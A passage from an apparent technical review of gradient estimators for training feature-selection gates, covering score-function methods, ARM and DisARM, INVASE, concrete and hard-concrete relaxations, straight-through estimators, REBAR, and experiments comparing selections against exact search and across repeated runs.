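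Gates that rarely open also add noise. If $L(1)$ is 1, $L(0)$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.01, the estimate is 100 when the gate opens, which happens in 1 flip out of 100, and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 1 and the variance is 99. For these values of $L$, Sornwanee gives the variance as $(1-p)/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

### One loss shared by many gates

With many gates, the estimate for each gate is the loss of the whole mask times that gate's score. If the selector closes both the cough gate and the important heart-rate gate in the same draw, the loss rises, and both gates' estimates use that higher loss. The effect of the cough gate becomes clear only over many draws, with the heart-rate gate open in some and closed in others.

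Suppose a review has 145 words, every gate opens with probability one half, and opening any gate changes the loss by the same amount $c$, whatever the other gates do. Even with the best constant baseline, the gradient estimate for one gate has a mean of $c$ and a variance of $144c^2$, because each of the other gates adds $c^2$. Its standard deviation is therefore twelve times the size of its mean. Averaging over 146 masks reduces the standard deviation to about the size of the mean, whereas switching the gates one at a time would give the exact gradient in the same number of runs.

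Arora and Teuscher (2025) faced a much larger version of this problem in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, where they learned masks over a network's weights. They write that the high variance of score-function estimators severely slows convergence and can make training unstable, and chose a smooth approximation to the flips instead.

### Baselines from other samples and from paired samples

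The simplest baseline is a moving average of recent losses. It removes a constant such as the 100 in the table, but it is the same for an obvious case of pneumonia and a puzzling one. A network that predicts the loss from the input can adapt the baseline to each patient, but this requires training another model.

Drawing several masks for the same input avoids the extra model. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes the leave-one-out version, where the baseline for each mask is the average loss of the other masks. With two flips in the example from the table, the estimate is 0 if the flips agree and −2 if they differ. Its variance is 1, compared with 4.5 for the plain average of two estimates. Adding 100 to the losses doesn't change the estimate, because the constant cancels. The same work also adds correction terms to the baseline that are built to average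 exactly zero, and tunes them during training to lower the variance.

Two independent flips often agree and then give no information about the gate. ARM, which Yin and Zhou introduced in 2019, makes them differ more often by computing both from the same random number $u$. The gate in one mask opens if $u$ is below $p$, and the gate in the other opens if $1-u$ is below $p$. Each gate still opens with probability $p$, but at $p=0.5$ they always come out opposite. ARM multiplies the difference between the two losses by a factor that depends on $u$. In the example, this gives estimates spread evenly between −2 and 0, with a variance of one third.

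DisARM, a 2020 refinement by Dong, Mnih and Tucker, removes the noise that comes from $u$ by averaging the factor over all values of $u$ that would have produced the same two masks. For one gate, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{L(1)-L(0)}{2\min(p,\,1-p)}\quad\text{if the two flips differ, and 0 if they agree.}$$

At $p=0.5$ the estimate is −1 every time, so its variance is zero without the need to choose a baseline. At $p=0.9$ the two flips differ in only 20% of pairs, and when they do, the estimate is five times the true gradient. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) trains binary variables with U2G, another unbiased estimator that uses two correlated samples.

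Pairing doesn't solve the problem of the shared loss, because the two masks usually differ in many gates at once. In the example with 145 words, DisARM has a variance of $144c^2$, the same as with the best constant baseline. DisARM doesn't require finding that baseline, but it runs the predictor twice.

### Newer unbiased estimators

Sornwanee's own method, from February 2026, needs only one run. In its simplest version, Long Jump, the gate opens with probability one half whatever $p$ is, and the loss is multiplied by $2p$ if the gate opened and by $2(1-p)$ if it didn't. The weighted loss averages to the expected loss, $pL(1)+(1-p)L(0)$. Because the weights change smoothly with $p$, backpropagation can differentiate them. It returns $2L(1)$ or $-2L(0)$, which average to the exact gradient. In the earlier case with $L(1)=1$ and $L(0)=0$, the variance is 1 for every $p$, compared with 99 for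 the score-function estimator at $p=0.01$.

Adding a constant to the losses still increases the noise, and the weights multiply across gates. With 30 gates whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the combined weight is nearly always close to zero and very rarely close to $2^{30}$, about a billion. The masks also don't follow the selector's probabilities, so a predictor trained on them would mostly receive inputs with roughly half the features missing.

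Sornwanee tested three versions on an artificial problem with up to 30 binary variables. The score to maximise depended only on how many variables were 1. With 30 variables, 12 to 18 ones scored 18 points and all ones scored 3. REINFORCE, ARM and DisARM tended to get stuck at a score of 3, while the new versions reached 18. RELAX, which subtracts a learned approximation to the loss and adds back its gradient, also did well but has to train that approximation. The problem suits Long Jump because 30 fair coin flips give between 12 and 18 ones about 80% of the time.

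*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) builds gradient estimators from the rare flips that backpropagation misses. It runs a random program at two almost equal parameter values with the same random numbers, so nearly every yes-or-no outcome is the same in both runs. It then concentrates its computation on the outcomes that differ, since only those contribute to the gradient. Leave-one-out baselines, DisARM and BitFlip1 are special cases that pair their samples differently. BitFlip1, for example, compares a mask with a copy that has one gate switched. For a model of a network queue, which is a long chain of yes-or-no events, a new estimator cut the variance by a factor of up to 16 after adjusting for computing time. In examples from finance and systems biology, other new estimators improved on existing methods by a factor of up to 370. Feature selection may benefit less, because these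 gains depend on the structure of the program, and a predictor that mixes all its inputs has little structure to use.

### How INVASE trains its selector

INVASE uses the score-function estimator with a learned baseline. Yoon and colleagues train three networks in turn, using the following steps for each patient in a batch.

1. The baseline network receives all the features and predicts the diagnosis. Its loss is $\ell_{\text{base}}$.
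2. The selector also receives all the features and outputs a probability for each gate. Independent flips then give a mask $m$.
3. The predictor receives the selected values and the mask itself, and predicts the diagnosis. Its loss is $\ell_{\text{pred}}$.
4. Backpropagation updates the baseline network and the predictor, each on its own loss.
5. The selector's parameters $\beta$ change according to the score-function rule, with a step size $\eta$:

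$$\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\big[\ell_{\text{pred}}-\ell_{\text{base}}+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_0\big]\,\nabla_\beta\log q_\beta(m\mid x).$$

In reinforcement learning, this arrangement is called an actor-critic method. The selector is the actor, which makes the random choices, and the predictor is the critic, which scores them. The predictor receives the mask so that it can tell a removed cough value from a true zero.

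The baseline network's loss is high for a patient whose diagnosis is surprising even with all the measurements. Subtracting this loss keeps the update from penalizing the mask for such a patient. Jethani and colleagues point out that the subtraction doesn't change the objective, because the baseline loss doesn't depend on the mask. Covert and colleagues note that the baseline network can be trained independently of the other two.

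The patient from the earlier sections has selector probabilities (0.9, 0.2, 0.7). Suppose the flips give the mask (1, 0, 1). The predictor's loss is 0.22, the baseline network's is 0.20 and the penalty is 0.1 for each open gate, so the bracket equals 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. A selector usually computes each probability by mapping an unrestricted number, the logit, to the range from 0 to 1. The score with respect to the logit is $m_i-p_i$, here (0.1, −0.2, 0.3). Multiplying by 0.22 gives (0.022, −0.044, 0.066), and the update subtracts a small multiple of these numbers from the logits. This makes the temperature and heart-rate gates less likely to open and the cough gate more likely.

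This is the wrong direction, since (1, 0, 1) had the lowest total of the masks compared earlier. The bracket is positive for all of those masks, so the update makes whichever one is drawn less likely. It does so more strongly for the worse masks, so the selector improves only over many draws. The baseline removes the patient's basic difficulty from the bracket but leaves the penalty in it. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* describes INVASE as applying the penalty directly to the selector's outputs instead. This gives the exact gradient of the expected penalty, and the sampled bracket shrinks from 0.22 to 0.02.

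A large penalty can stop learning. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, adapted INVASE to find which of a robot's possible actions matter, and report that with a large λ, INVASE tends to remove every variable, including the useful ones. Early in training, the predictor has not yet learned to use the features, so closing gates barely worsens its predictions and reduces the penalty. Once the gates are closed, the predictor rarely receives the features it needs to learn from. Sun and Wang therefore start λ at zero and raise it gradually. Ellinson and colleagues do the same in their method, with λ growing as the square of the training time.

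Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slow training to the actor-critic method. The selector receives only one number for each mask, the loss, so it needs many draws to learn which gates affected the loss. The predictor also keeps changing, so the same mask can have a different loss a few steps later. Backpropagation through the predictor gives a much more detailed signal, the slope of the loss with respect to every masked input at once, but INVASE uses those slopes only to train the predictor.

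## How do relaxed gates let gradients through, and what do they change?

Relaxed gates let the selector learn from the predictor's gradients, which INVASE does not use to train its selector. A relaxed gate is a random number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the selector's output, so backpropagation can continue from the loss through the predictor and the gate into the selector. One run of the predictor then gives a separate gradient for each gate. However, the predictor trains on partly open gates, and training minimises a different objective from the one in which coin flips set the gates.

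### Turning a random choice into a maximum

The most common relaxation starts from the Gumbel-max trick, an older method for drawing one item from several. In the softmax example, scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.6 gave the three features weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35. To pick one feature with these probabilities, a program draws a uniform random number $u$ for each feature, converts it into Gumbel noise $g=-\log(-\log u)$, adds the noise to the feature's score and picks the feature with the largest sum.

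| | Body temperature | Cough | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Random number $u$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Noise $g$ | 0.09 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 1.09 | −0.13 | 2.10 |
| Choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Heart rate wins this draw, although body temperature has the highest score. Each feature wins a draw with probability equal to its softmax weight. This is because, if $v$ is one of the sums, $e^{-v}$ behaves like the random waiting time until an alarm clock with average rate $e^{\text{score}}$ rings. The largest sum gives the shortest waiting time, so its clock rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the total of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

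The noise does not depend on the selector, so each sum changes smoothly with its score. Sampling a gate by comparing $u$ with $p$, as in the previous section, also keeps the noise separate from the selector. The advantage of the Gumbel-max trick is that its only jump is the choice of the largest sum, which softmax can approximate with a smooth function.

### The concrete relaxation

Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently made this substitution. They divide the noisy scores by a constant β and apply softmax:

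$$X_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_k+g_k)/\beta\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log\alpha_i+g_i)/\beta\big)},$$

where $\log\alpha_k$ is the score of item $k$. The usual name for β is the temperature, which has nothing to do with the patient's. With β at 2/3, the draw in the table gives (0.17, 0.03, 0.80) instead of (0, 0, 1). With β at 0.1, the heart rate gets more than 0.9999. As β approaches zero, the vector approaches the hard choice.

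L2X selects a fixed number of features, $k$. For each input, it draws $k$ such vectors and gives each feature its largest value across them. For $k=2$, draws of (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) and (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) produce the mask (0.90, 0.03, 0.92). Both draws can also have their largest value at the same feature, and then only one gate is nearly open. With the weights above, this happens in about 42% of cases.

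A single gate is a choice between open, with score $\log\alpha$, and closed, with score 0. Here α is the odds of opening, $p/(1-p)$, so $\log\alpha$ is the logit that the selector outputs. Only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and this difference has the same distribution as $\log u-\log(1-u)$ for one uniform number $u$. The relaxed gate, or binary concrete variable, is therefore

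$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The value of $s$ exceeds one half exactly when the expression in brackets is positive. That requires $u/(1-u)>1/\alpha$, or equivalently $u>1-p$, which happens with probability $p$. The temperature β only divides the expression, so it can't change the sign. Rounding a relaxed gate to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore gives 1 with the selector's probability $p$ at any temperature, and the selector can switch from relaxed gates to hard ones without changing its parameters.

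For the heart-rate gate in the running example, $p$ is 0.7 and $\log\alpha$ is 0.85. If $u$ is 0.4 and β is 2/3, the relaxed gate is 0.66, where the hard gate would be 1. Its slope with respect to $\log\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\log\alpha}=\frac{s(1-s)}{\beta},$$

which is 0.34 here. Backpropagation multiplies this by the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. If opening the gate a little further lowers the loss at a rate of 0.3, the gradient for the logit is about −0.10, and the next step raises the logit.

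### What the temperature trades off

The table is for a gate with $\log\alpha=0$, whose hard version opens half the time. The last two columns describe the slope $s(1-s)/\beta$, which is the gradient estimate when the loss is the gate itself. With hard gates, the expected loss is $p$, and its true slope with respect to $\log\alpha$ is $p(1-p)=0.25$.

| β | Samples between 0.1 and 0.9 | Average slope | Variance of the slope |
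|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| 2/3 | 62% | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.25 | 4.1 |

At a high temperature β, the gradient estimates vary little, but their average is wrong. Lowering β brings the average close to the true gradient, but then nearly every slope is close to zero and a few are very large. For small β, the variance grows roughly as $1/(24\beta)$, so β can't be reduced to zero.

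The compromise is attractive when there are many gates. In the example of a 145-word review, every gate opens half the time and changes the loss by $c$. Even with the best constant baseline, the score-function estimate of a gate's gradient has the correct mean of $0.25c$ but a standard deviation of $3c$, twelve times the mean. At β = 2/3, a concrete gate's estimate has a mean of $0.20c$ and a standard deviation of $0.13c$. This estimate doesn't depend on the other gates, because the loss in this example has the same slope whatever their values.

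Training relaxed gates requires a predictor that accepts fractional gate values and has usable gradients at those values. This rules out a program that takes in a record and returns a diagnosis without giving access to its internal calculation. The score-function estimator works with such a program because it requires only the loss.

Concrete gates never fully remove a feature during training, because their samples are not exactly 0 or 1 at any temperature. The predictor can therefore learn to use the cough in every training example, no matter how low a probability the selector gives it.

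A gate can also transmit information through its own value. Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed variable with $n$ states can carry much more than the $\log_2 n$ bits of a discrete one if its samples can cluster around a precise value inside the interval. For a two-state gate, such clusters can't form if β is at most 1. In one experiment, Maddison and colleagues trained a network with relaxed units to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. At the higher temperatures, the units settled on values inside the interval, and the network performed worse once the units became discrete.

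For choices among $n$ items, the guarantee against such clusters requires a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$. With eight items that limit is 1/7, but 2/3 worked best in practice. Maddison and colleagues found that 2/3 was the best single value across two, four and eight items, and they recommend starting near it.

### Stretching and clipping the gate

Louizos and colleagues wanted exact zeros so that a network could skip the parts it had pruned. Their hard concrete gate takes a concrete sample, stretches its range from (0, 1) to a wider interval $(\gamma,\zeta)$, and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

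$$\bar{s}=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\bar{s})\big).$$

All the experiments used limits of −0.1 and 1.1 and a temperature of 2/3. With these limits, every $s$ below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and every $s$ above 11/12 becomes exactly 1.

The chance of a non-zero gate has a closed form. The probability that $s$ falls below a value $a$ is $\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\alpha\big)$. Setting $a$ to the value that stretches to zero and subtracting the result from one gives

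$$P(z\neq 0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

At $\log\alpha=0$, a gate has an 83% probability of being nonzero. About 17% of such gates are exactly 0, another 17% are exactly 1, and 66% lie in between. Adding up the probability of being nonzero over all gates gives the expected L0 count, which training can penalise directly, without sampling.

Hard concrete gates are open (non-zero) more often than the coin-flip gates they replace. In the running example, the selector's probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, but the hard concrete gates are open with probabilities 0.98, 0.55 and 0.92. The expected number of open gates is therefore 2.45 instead of 1.8. A coin flip would close the cough gate 80% of the time, while the hard concrete gate closes only 45% of the time. To reach 80%, the selector would have to lower its probability for that gate to about 0.05.

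Clipping brings back part of the original problem. If a draw falls below zero or above one, a small change in $\log\alpha$ doesn't change the gate, so the selector gets no gradient from the prediction loss. For the cough gate, this happens in half of all draws. The noise reduces the problem, because even a gate that is usually closed sometimes opens, and the selector does get a gradient from those draws. Sparsemax has no noise to help in this way.

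Because the cough gate is exactly zero in some draws, the predictor also has to learn to predict without the cough. When the gate is slightly open, the predictor still receives the full yes-or-no answer.

### Gaussian gates and HardKuma

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* uses the same clipping with a simpler source of randomness. Each stochastic gate, or STG, is

$$z=\max\big(0,\min(1,\mu+\varepsilon)\big),$$

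where μ is a learned number and ε is normal noise with a fixed standard deviation ν. The chance of a non-zero gate is $\Phi(\mu/\nu)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training starts with every μ at 0.5. If ν were also 0.5, 16% of the gates would be exactly 0 at the start, 16% exactly 1 and 68% in between, much like hard concrete. Wherever clipping doesn't apply, the gate's slope with respect to μ is 1, so μ receives the slope of the loss unchanged. The reason for using normal noise is that the noise in concrete gates produces extreme values more often, which can make the selected set vary from run to run.

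*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network to compute μ from context variables, such as a patient's age. One example uses images of the digits 4 and 9 at different rotations. A single mask for all images has to cover the relevant pixels at every angle, so it mostly traces the rotation. With the angle as context, the selected pixels turn with the digit. If the context is age, patients of the same age would share one mask after training, when the noise is removed. A feature outside that mask then can't affect any prediction within the age group. Ordinary instance-wise selection doesn't guarantee this.

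HardKuma, which Bastings, Aziz and Titov introduced in 2019 for text rationales, stretches and clips a Kumaraswamy variable instead of a concrete one. This variable lies between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$, which give the selector more freedom over how often a gate is exactly 0 and how often it is exactly 1. A program can sample it from a uniform number $u$ as $(1-(1-u)^{1/b})^{1/a}$, which is smooth in both parameters. With $a=b=1$, the variable is uniform, and stretching it to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clipping it to [0, 1] produces exact zeros in 8% of draws and exact ones in another 8%.

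### Hard values forward, smooth slopes backward

The straight-through estimator keeps the gates fully hard when the predictor runs. It changes only the backward pass, treating the jump from probability to coin flip as if it had a slope of 1. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, but got better results without it.

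This method trains the predictor on exact zeros and ones, as in the masks it will receive later, but introduces error into the selector's gradient. When a gate is closed in the current draw, the estimator returns the slope of the loss at 0, whereas the true gradient is the loss at 1 minus the loss at 0. The two are equal if the loss is linear between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the heart-rate gate opens, with almost all of the fall in the first tenth of the way because a small signal is enough for the predictor. The estimator then returns about −3 when the gate is closed and about 0 when it is open, but the true gradient is −0.3.

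Gu, Levine and colleagues (*MuProp*, 2015) describe straight-through estimates as biased but low in variance. They say the method works well in practice, probably because it resembles ordinary backpropagation. Their own unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain tasks, which they take as a sign that unbiased estimators are more reliable.

Jang and colleagues combine the two ideas in the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which rounds a concrete sample for the forward pass and uses the slope of that same sample for the backward pass, so both passes share the same noise. The original straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the average, which is the same whatever the draw. Jang and colleagues argue that this mismatch between the passes can increase the variance.

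### A loss that only a half-open gate can lower

With a loss of $L(s)=(s-0.5)^2$ on a single gate, a hard gate's loss is 0.25 whether it is open or closed. Its expected loss is therefore 0.25 at any probability of opening, and the true gradient is zero everywhere. A soft gate can reach zero loss by taking the value 0.5. Noise keeps a concrete gate from staying at 0.5, but many of its samples fall nearby. The table shows the results, with β at 2/3 for the concrete gate.

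| Probability $p$ | Expected loss, hard gate | Expected loss, concrete gate | True gradient | Average straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.8 |

Training with concrete gates therefore moves $p$ towards one half, although this does not reduce the expected loss for a hard gate. A lower temperature weakens this effect but does not remove it. With β at 0.1, the expected loss at $p=0.5$ is 0.225.

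The straight-through estimator also pushes probabilities toward one half, but for a different reason. The slope of the loss is 1 when the gate is open and −1 when it is closed, so the average estimate is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Even at $p=0.5$, where the average is correct, each draw gives an estimate of either 1 or −1.

The example is artificial, but the same dip appears whenever a predictor does better with part of a feature than with all or none of it. For instance, a predictor that gives too much weight to the heart rate may predict best with the gate half open.

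In *REBAR*, Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test with the target at 0.45 instead of 0.5. The loss is then 0.2025 with the gate closed and 0.3025 with it open, so the best probability of opening the gate is zero. Their concrete estimator settled on a probability strictly between 0 and 1, while all the unbiased estimators tested reached the best loss. Lowering the temperature was enough to get an acceptable result on this simple problem.

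The straight-through estimator also fails on this loss. At $p=0.2$, its average gradient is −0.5 but the true gradient is +0.1, so training raises $p$ when it should lower it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimate has the right sign when the network has only one layer of random units. This example has one random unit and the sign is wrong, so their claim can't hold for every loss.

The dip can't occur with hard gates because the expected loss is linear in each probability. *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (Khorasani, Najar and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for learning causal graphs, with a hard gate for each possible arrow. The lowest expected loss over all probabilities equals the lowest loss over all graphs, even when the model's other parameters are trained at the same time. The result doesn't cover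 how noisy the gradients are or whether training finds the minimum. The equality isn't guaranteed for relaxed gates, because they evaluate the loss between the hard masks, where it can take any shape.

Maddison and colleagues state that concrete gradients are unbiased for the relaxed objective and biased for the discrete one. Calling them unbiased without naming the objective is misleading, because people want to explain the discrete selection. Maddison and colleagues still count being unbiased for the relaxed objective as an advantage over straight-through, since nobody had shown straight-through gradients to be the gradients of any loss.

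### Using a relaxed sample as a baseline

REBAR uses relaxed gates only to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, and leaves the objective with hard gates unchanged. It starts from the score-function estimator, where a good baseline should be close to the loss of the sampled mask, so the loss of a similar relaxed mask is an obvious candidate.

1. Draw $u$ and compute the relaxed gate $s$. Rounding it gives the hard gate $m$.
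2. Draw a second relaxed gate $\tilde{s}$ at random from those that round to the same $m$.
3. Combine the three losses into the estimate

$$\big[L(m)-\eta L(\tilde{s})\big]\frac{\partial\log q(m)}{\partial\log\alpha}+\eta\,\frac{\partial L(s)}{\partial\log\alpha}-\eta\,\frac{\partial L(\tilde{s})}{\partial\log\alpha}.$$

The number η sets the strength of the correction. With η at zero, only the ordinary score-function estimate remains.

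The baseline $L(\tilde{s})$ depends on the sampled gate, which would normally bias the gradient estimate. The last two terms remove this bias exactly, because their difference equals, on average, what the baseline subtracts. In the example with a target of one half, the REBAR estimate therefore averages to the correct gradient of zero at any temperature.

With many gates, the relaxed mask has an advantage over a constant baseline. If the sampled hard mask closes the important heart-rate gate, the matching relaxed mask nearly closes it too, and both losses rise. Subtracting the relaxed mask's loss from the hard mask's loss therefore removes much of the noise that the heart-rate gate would otherwise add to the cough gate's estimate. It removes more when the predictor's loss on the relaxed mask closely follows its loss on the hard mask.

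Since the temperature affects only the variance, REBAR can adjust it during training to minimize the variance, and does the same with η. When Tucker and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to model images of handwritten characters, a fixed temperature of 0.1 reduced the variance early in training but became less effective later, while the adjusted temperature kept its advantage. Each REBAR step takes about twice as much computation as a step with concrete gates. RELAX, the estimator from Sornwanee's comparison in the previous section, works in a similar way.

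### Lowering the temperature and fixing the final mask

Annealing can narrow the gap between relaxed and hard gates by starting training at a high temperature and gradually lowering it. The early gradients then have little noise, and the later gates are nearly hard. Jang and colleagues used the schedule $\max(0.5,\,e^{-rt})$ at training step $t$ for their image-generating networks. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 steps if $r$ is $10^{-4}$, or 69,000 if $r$ is $10^{-5}$. For completing the lower halves of digits, they found annealing unnecessary and kept the temperature at 1. Maddison and colleagues also kept their temperatures fixed. Annealing stops above zero because the variance of the gradients grows as the temperature falls, so the gates are still not fully hard at the end of training.

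After training, someone has to decide what counts as the selection. For the patient in the running example, the main options give different answers.

| Final gate | Body temperature | Cough | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at $p=0.5$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard sample | 1 with probability 0.9 | 1 with probability 0.2 | 1 with probability 0.7 |
| Hard concrete without noise | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
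| Chance that the hard concrete gate is non-zero | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Sampling matches the discrete objective, and Jang et al. and Maddison et al. both evaluated their networks with discrete samples. But a sampled mask is an unstable explanation, because the same patient gets the mask (1, 0, 1) only about half the time. Reporting the probabilities avoids this instability but leaves readers to judge what 0.55 means. Readers also need to know which probability is being reported, since the value for the cough is 0.2 in one row and 0.55 in another.

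The third row follows the rule of Louizos and colleagues, who drop the noise and then stretch and clip $\sigma(\log\alpha)$. The cough gate ends at 0.14, so the final mask is soft. A gate closes completely only if its $p$ is at most 1/12. A factor of 0.14 does no harm in a pruned network, where it becomes part of the weight, but in an explanation it means that the predictor still receives the cough. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* also drops the noise and clips μ. On artificial data, all the gates ended at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, training until the gates settle can overfit the predictor, so the advice is to stop early and apply a cut-off such as 0.5.

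A threshold settles which features are selected, but it can discard one that the predictor relied on during training. Suppose the record holds body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and each gate is open with probability 0.45. At least one of the two is open in 70% of training draws, so the predictor usually receives the temperature. A threshold of 0.5 closes both gates, which removes the temperature entirely.

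Rounding can also expose a predictor to masks that were absent from its training. With concrete gates, it always received some trace of the cough, but after rounding it receives none. In *ConSA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this with further training. They use hard concrete gates to decide which attention heads of a language model read the whole text and which read only a window of recent tokens. Each gate starts with a logit of 5, so nearly every head begins by reading the whole text. After learning the gates on a billion tokens, they round each one according to the sign of its logit and train the model for another 100 billion tokens with the mask fixed. While learning the gates, they hold the expected share of windowed heads at a chosen target, but their formula treats the chance that a gate is non-zero as the gate's average value. The two agree only once the gates have settled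 near 0 or 1. At a logit of zero, for example, the chance is 0.83 and the average is 0.5.

Feature selection models can also be trained further on the rounded masks. Without this training, the predictor should at least be tested with the rounded masks, because its accuracy with relaxed gates may come partly from features that the explanation leaves out.

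## Does the way a gate is trained change which features it selects?

Two training methods can select different features from the same data for the same kind of predictor. Noisy gradients may prevent training from reaching the best mask. Training with relaxed gates minimises a different objective, so its best mask may not be the best hard mask. For short inputs, exact search can find the best mask to compare with each method's selection.

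### A test against exact search

De Cao and colleagues made this comparison on a small, trained sentiment classifier that they kept fixed. They used exact search to find the smallest set of words in each sentence that preserved the classifier's prediction. A 25-word sentence has about 34 million possible masks, so they left out longer sentences, keeping 54% of the data. They then looked for the same sets by gradient descent, once with hard concrete gates and once with the score-function estimator and a moving-average baseline. Each sentence had its own gate parameters, so there was no selector network.

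| Agreement with exact search | Score function | Hard concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74.69 | 81.26 |
| Recall | 80.82 | 85.89 |
| F1 | 73.57 | 80.75 |
| Sentences with the optimal set | 8.83% | 32.67% |
| Words kept | 33.13% | 30.58% |

Precision is the percentage of the words a method selected that exact search also kept, and recall is the percentage of the words exact search kept that the method also selected. F1 is lower than both, presumably because it is averaged over sentences. The two methods kept similar shares of the words, but hard concrete gates found the optimal set almost four times as often, though still in only a third of the sentences.

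This test isolates the effect of the estimator unusually well because the classifier was fixed and there was no selector, but it covers only one small network and short sentences. In the earlier example of a 145-word review, the standard deviation of the score-function gradient was twelve times its mean. For 25 words the factor would be about five, so the gap may be wider for longer texts. The test also measures optimisation, not the quality of the explanation. De Cao and colleagues argue that the smallest sufficient set can leave out words the classifier used.

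The score-function estimator might also do better with a stronger baseline. In *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024) combined it with control variates, a family of noise-reducing corrections that includes baselines. They sampled masks with exactly $k$ open gates, computed the score with a discrete Fourier transform, and got results competitive with existing methods in feature selection. The weak result in the sentiment test may therefore come from the baseline more than from the score-function approach.

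*SIMPLE* (2022) describes another estimator for masks with exactly $k$ open gates. The forward pass uses a hard sample, and the backward pass uses each feature's exact probability of being in the sample, whereas the straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses probabilities that already contain the random noise of the draw. For $k=1$, using the exact probabilities lowered both the bias and the variance of the gradient without extra computation. However, a better gradient does not always change which features are selected.

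### Do repeated runs agree?

Exact search is infeasible for an image of 784 pixels. The experiments in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* instead compare repeated training runs, because a selection is hard to interpret if it changes with the random starting values. Two otherwise identical networks learned to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, one with the Gaussian gates (STG) and one with hard concrete gates. The researchers tuned both penalties to keep about six pixels and trained each network 20 times.

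The number of selected pixels had a variance of 1 with STG and 3.8 with hard concrete. Accuracy was similar, at 92.4% with STG and 91.7% with hard concrete. The variances don't show whether the runs selected the same pixels, but in an overlay of the selections from all 20 runs, STG's look much more consistent. Neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, so two runs can select different pixels and be equally right.

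A second comparison used gene-expression and clinical data from breast cancer patients, with 221 features and five random splits into training and test data. The models ranked patients by expected survival and were scored by the share of patient pairs they put in the right order. STG selected 2 features in every split and scored 0.633. Hard concrete selected 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.72, and scored 0.615. The difference between the two methods is therefore partly one of sparsity.

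The paper attributes the instability to the more extreme noise in hard concrete gates. The experiments don't establish this, because the two gates also differ in how they turn noise into a gate value. Using Gaussian noise in an otherwise unchanged hard concrete gate would test whether the noise is the cause.

The same paper tests gates without noise in a linear regression where 10 of 64 features mattered. The noise-free gates needed fewer samples than the LASSO to identify those 10, and both kinds of noisy gate needed fewer still. Without noise, a gate that closes early stays closed. In one run with STG's noisy gates, the gate of a feature that mattered closed but reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

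Later evidence on the stability of hard concrete is indirect, but some of it is more favourable. De Cao and colleagues trained their full method, which does use a selector network, five times on a 12-layer BERT model. The scores for input words, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across the runs. But BERT stayed fixed, whereas the digit networks learned their weights together with the gates, so their results could vary more between runs. The scores were also probabilities that a gate is non-zero, and a small change in probability can change the final yes-or-no selection.

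### Duplicate selections

Repeated runs can also disagree because training gets stuck. *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (2019) introduced a global selection method with $k$ separate selector nodes. Each node draws a concrete vector over all the features and outputs the sum of the features weighted by that vector. The temperature falls during training, and afterwards each node keeps the feature with its highest score. A decoder network reconstructs all the original features from the selected ones or predicts a label.

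As with the draws in L2X, two nodes can select the same feature. If three nodes select body temperature, body temperature and heart rate, the model has used three nodes to select two features. In *Indirectly Parameterized Concrete Autoencoders*, Nilsson, Wijk and colleagues (2024) measured this duplication with the unique percentage, which is the number of distinct features selected divided by the number of nodes. In this example it is 67%. On most of their six datasets, the reconstruction error jumped during training, and the jumps coincided with changes in the unique percentage. This correlation does not show whether duplicates cause the jumps.

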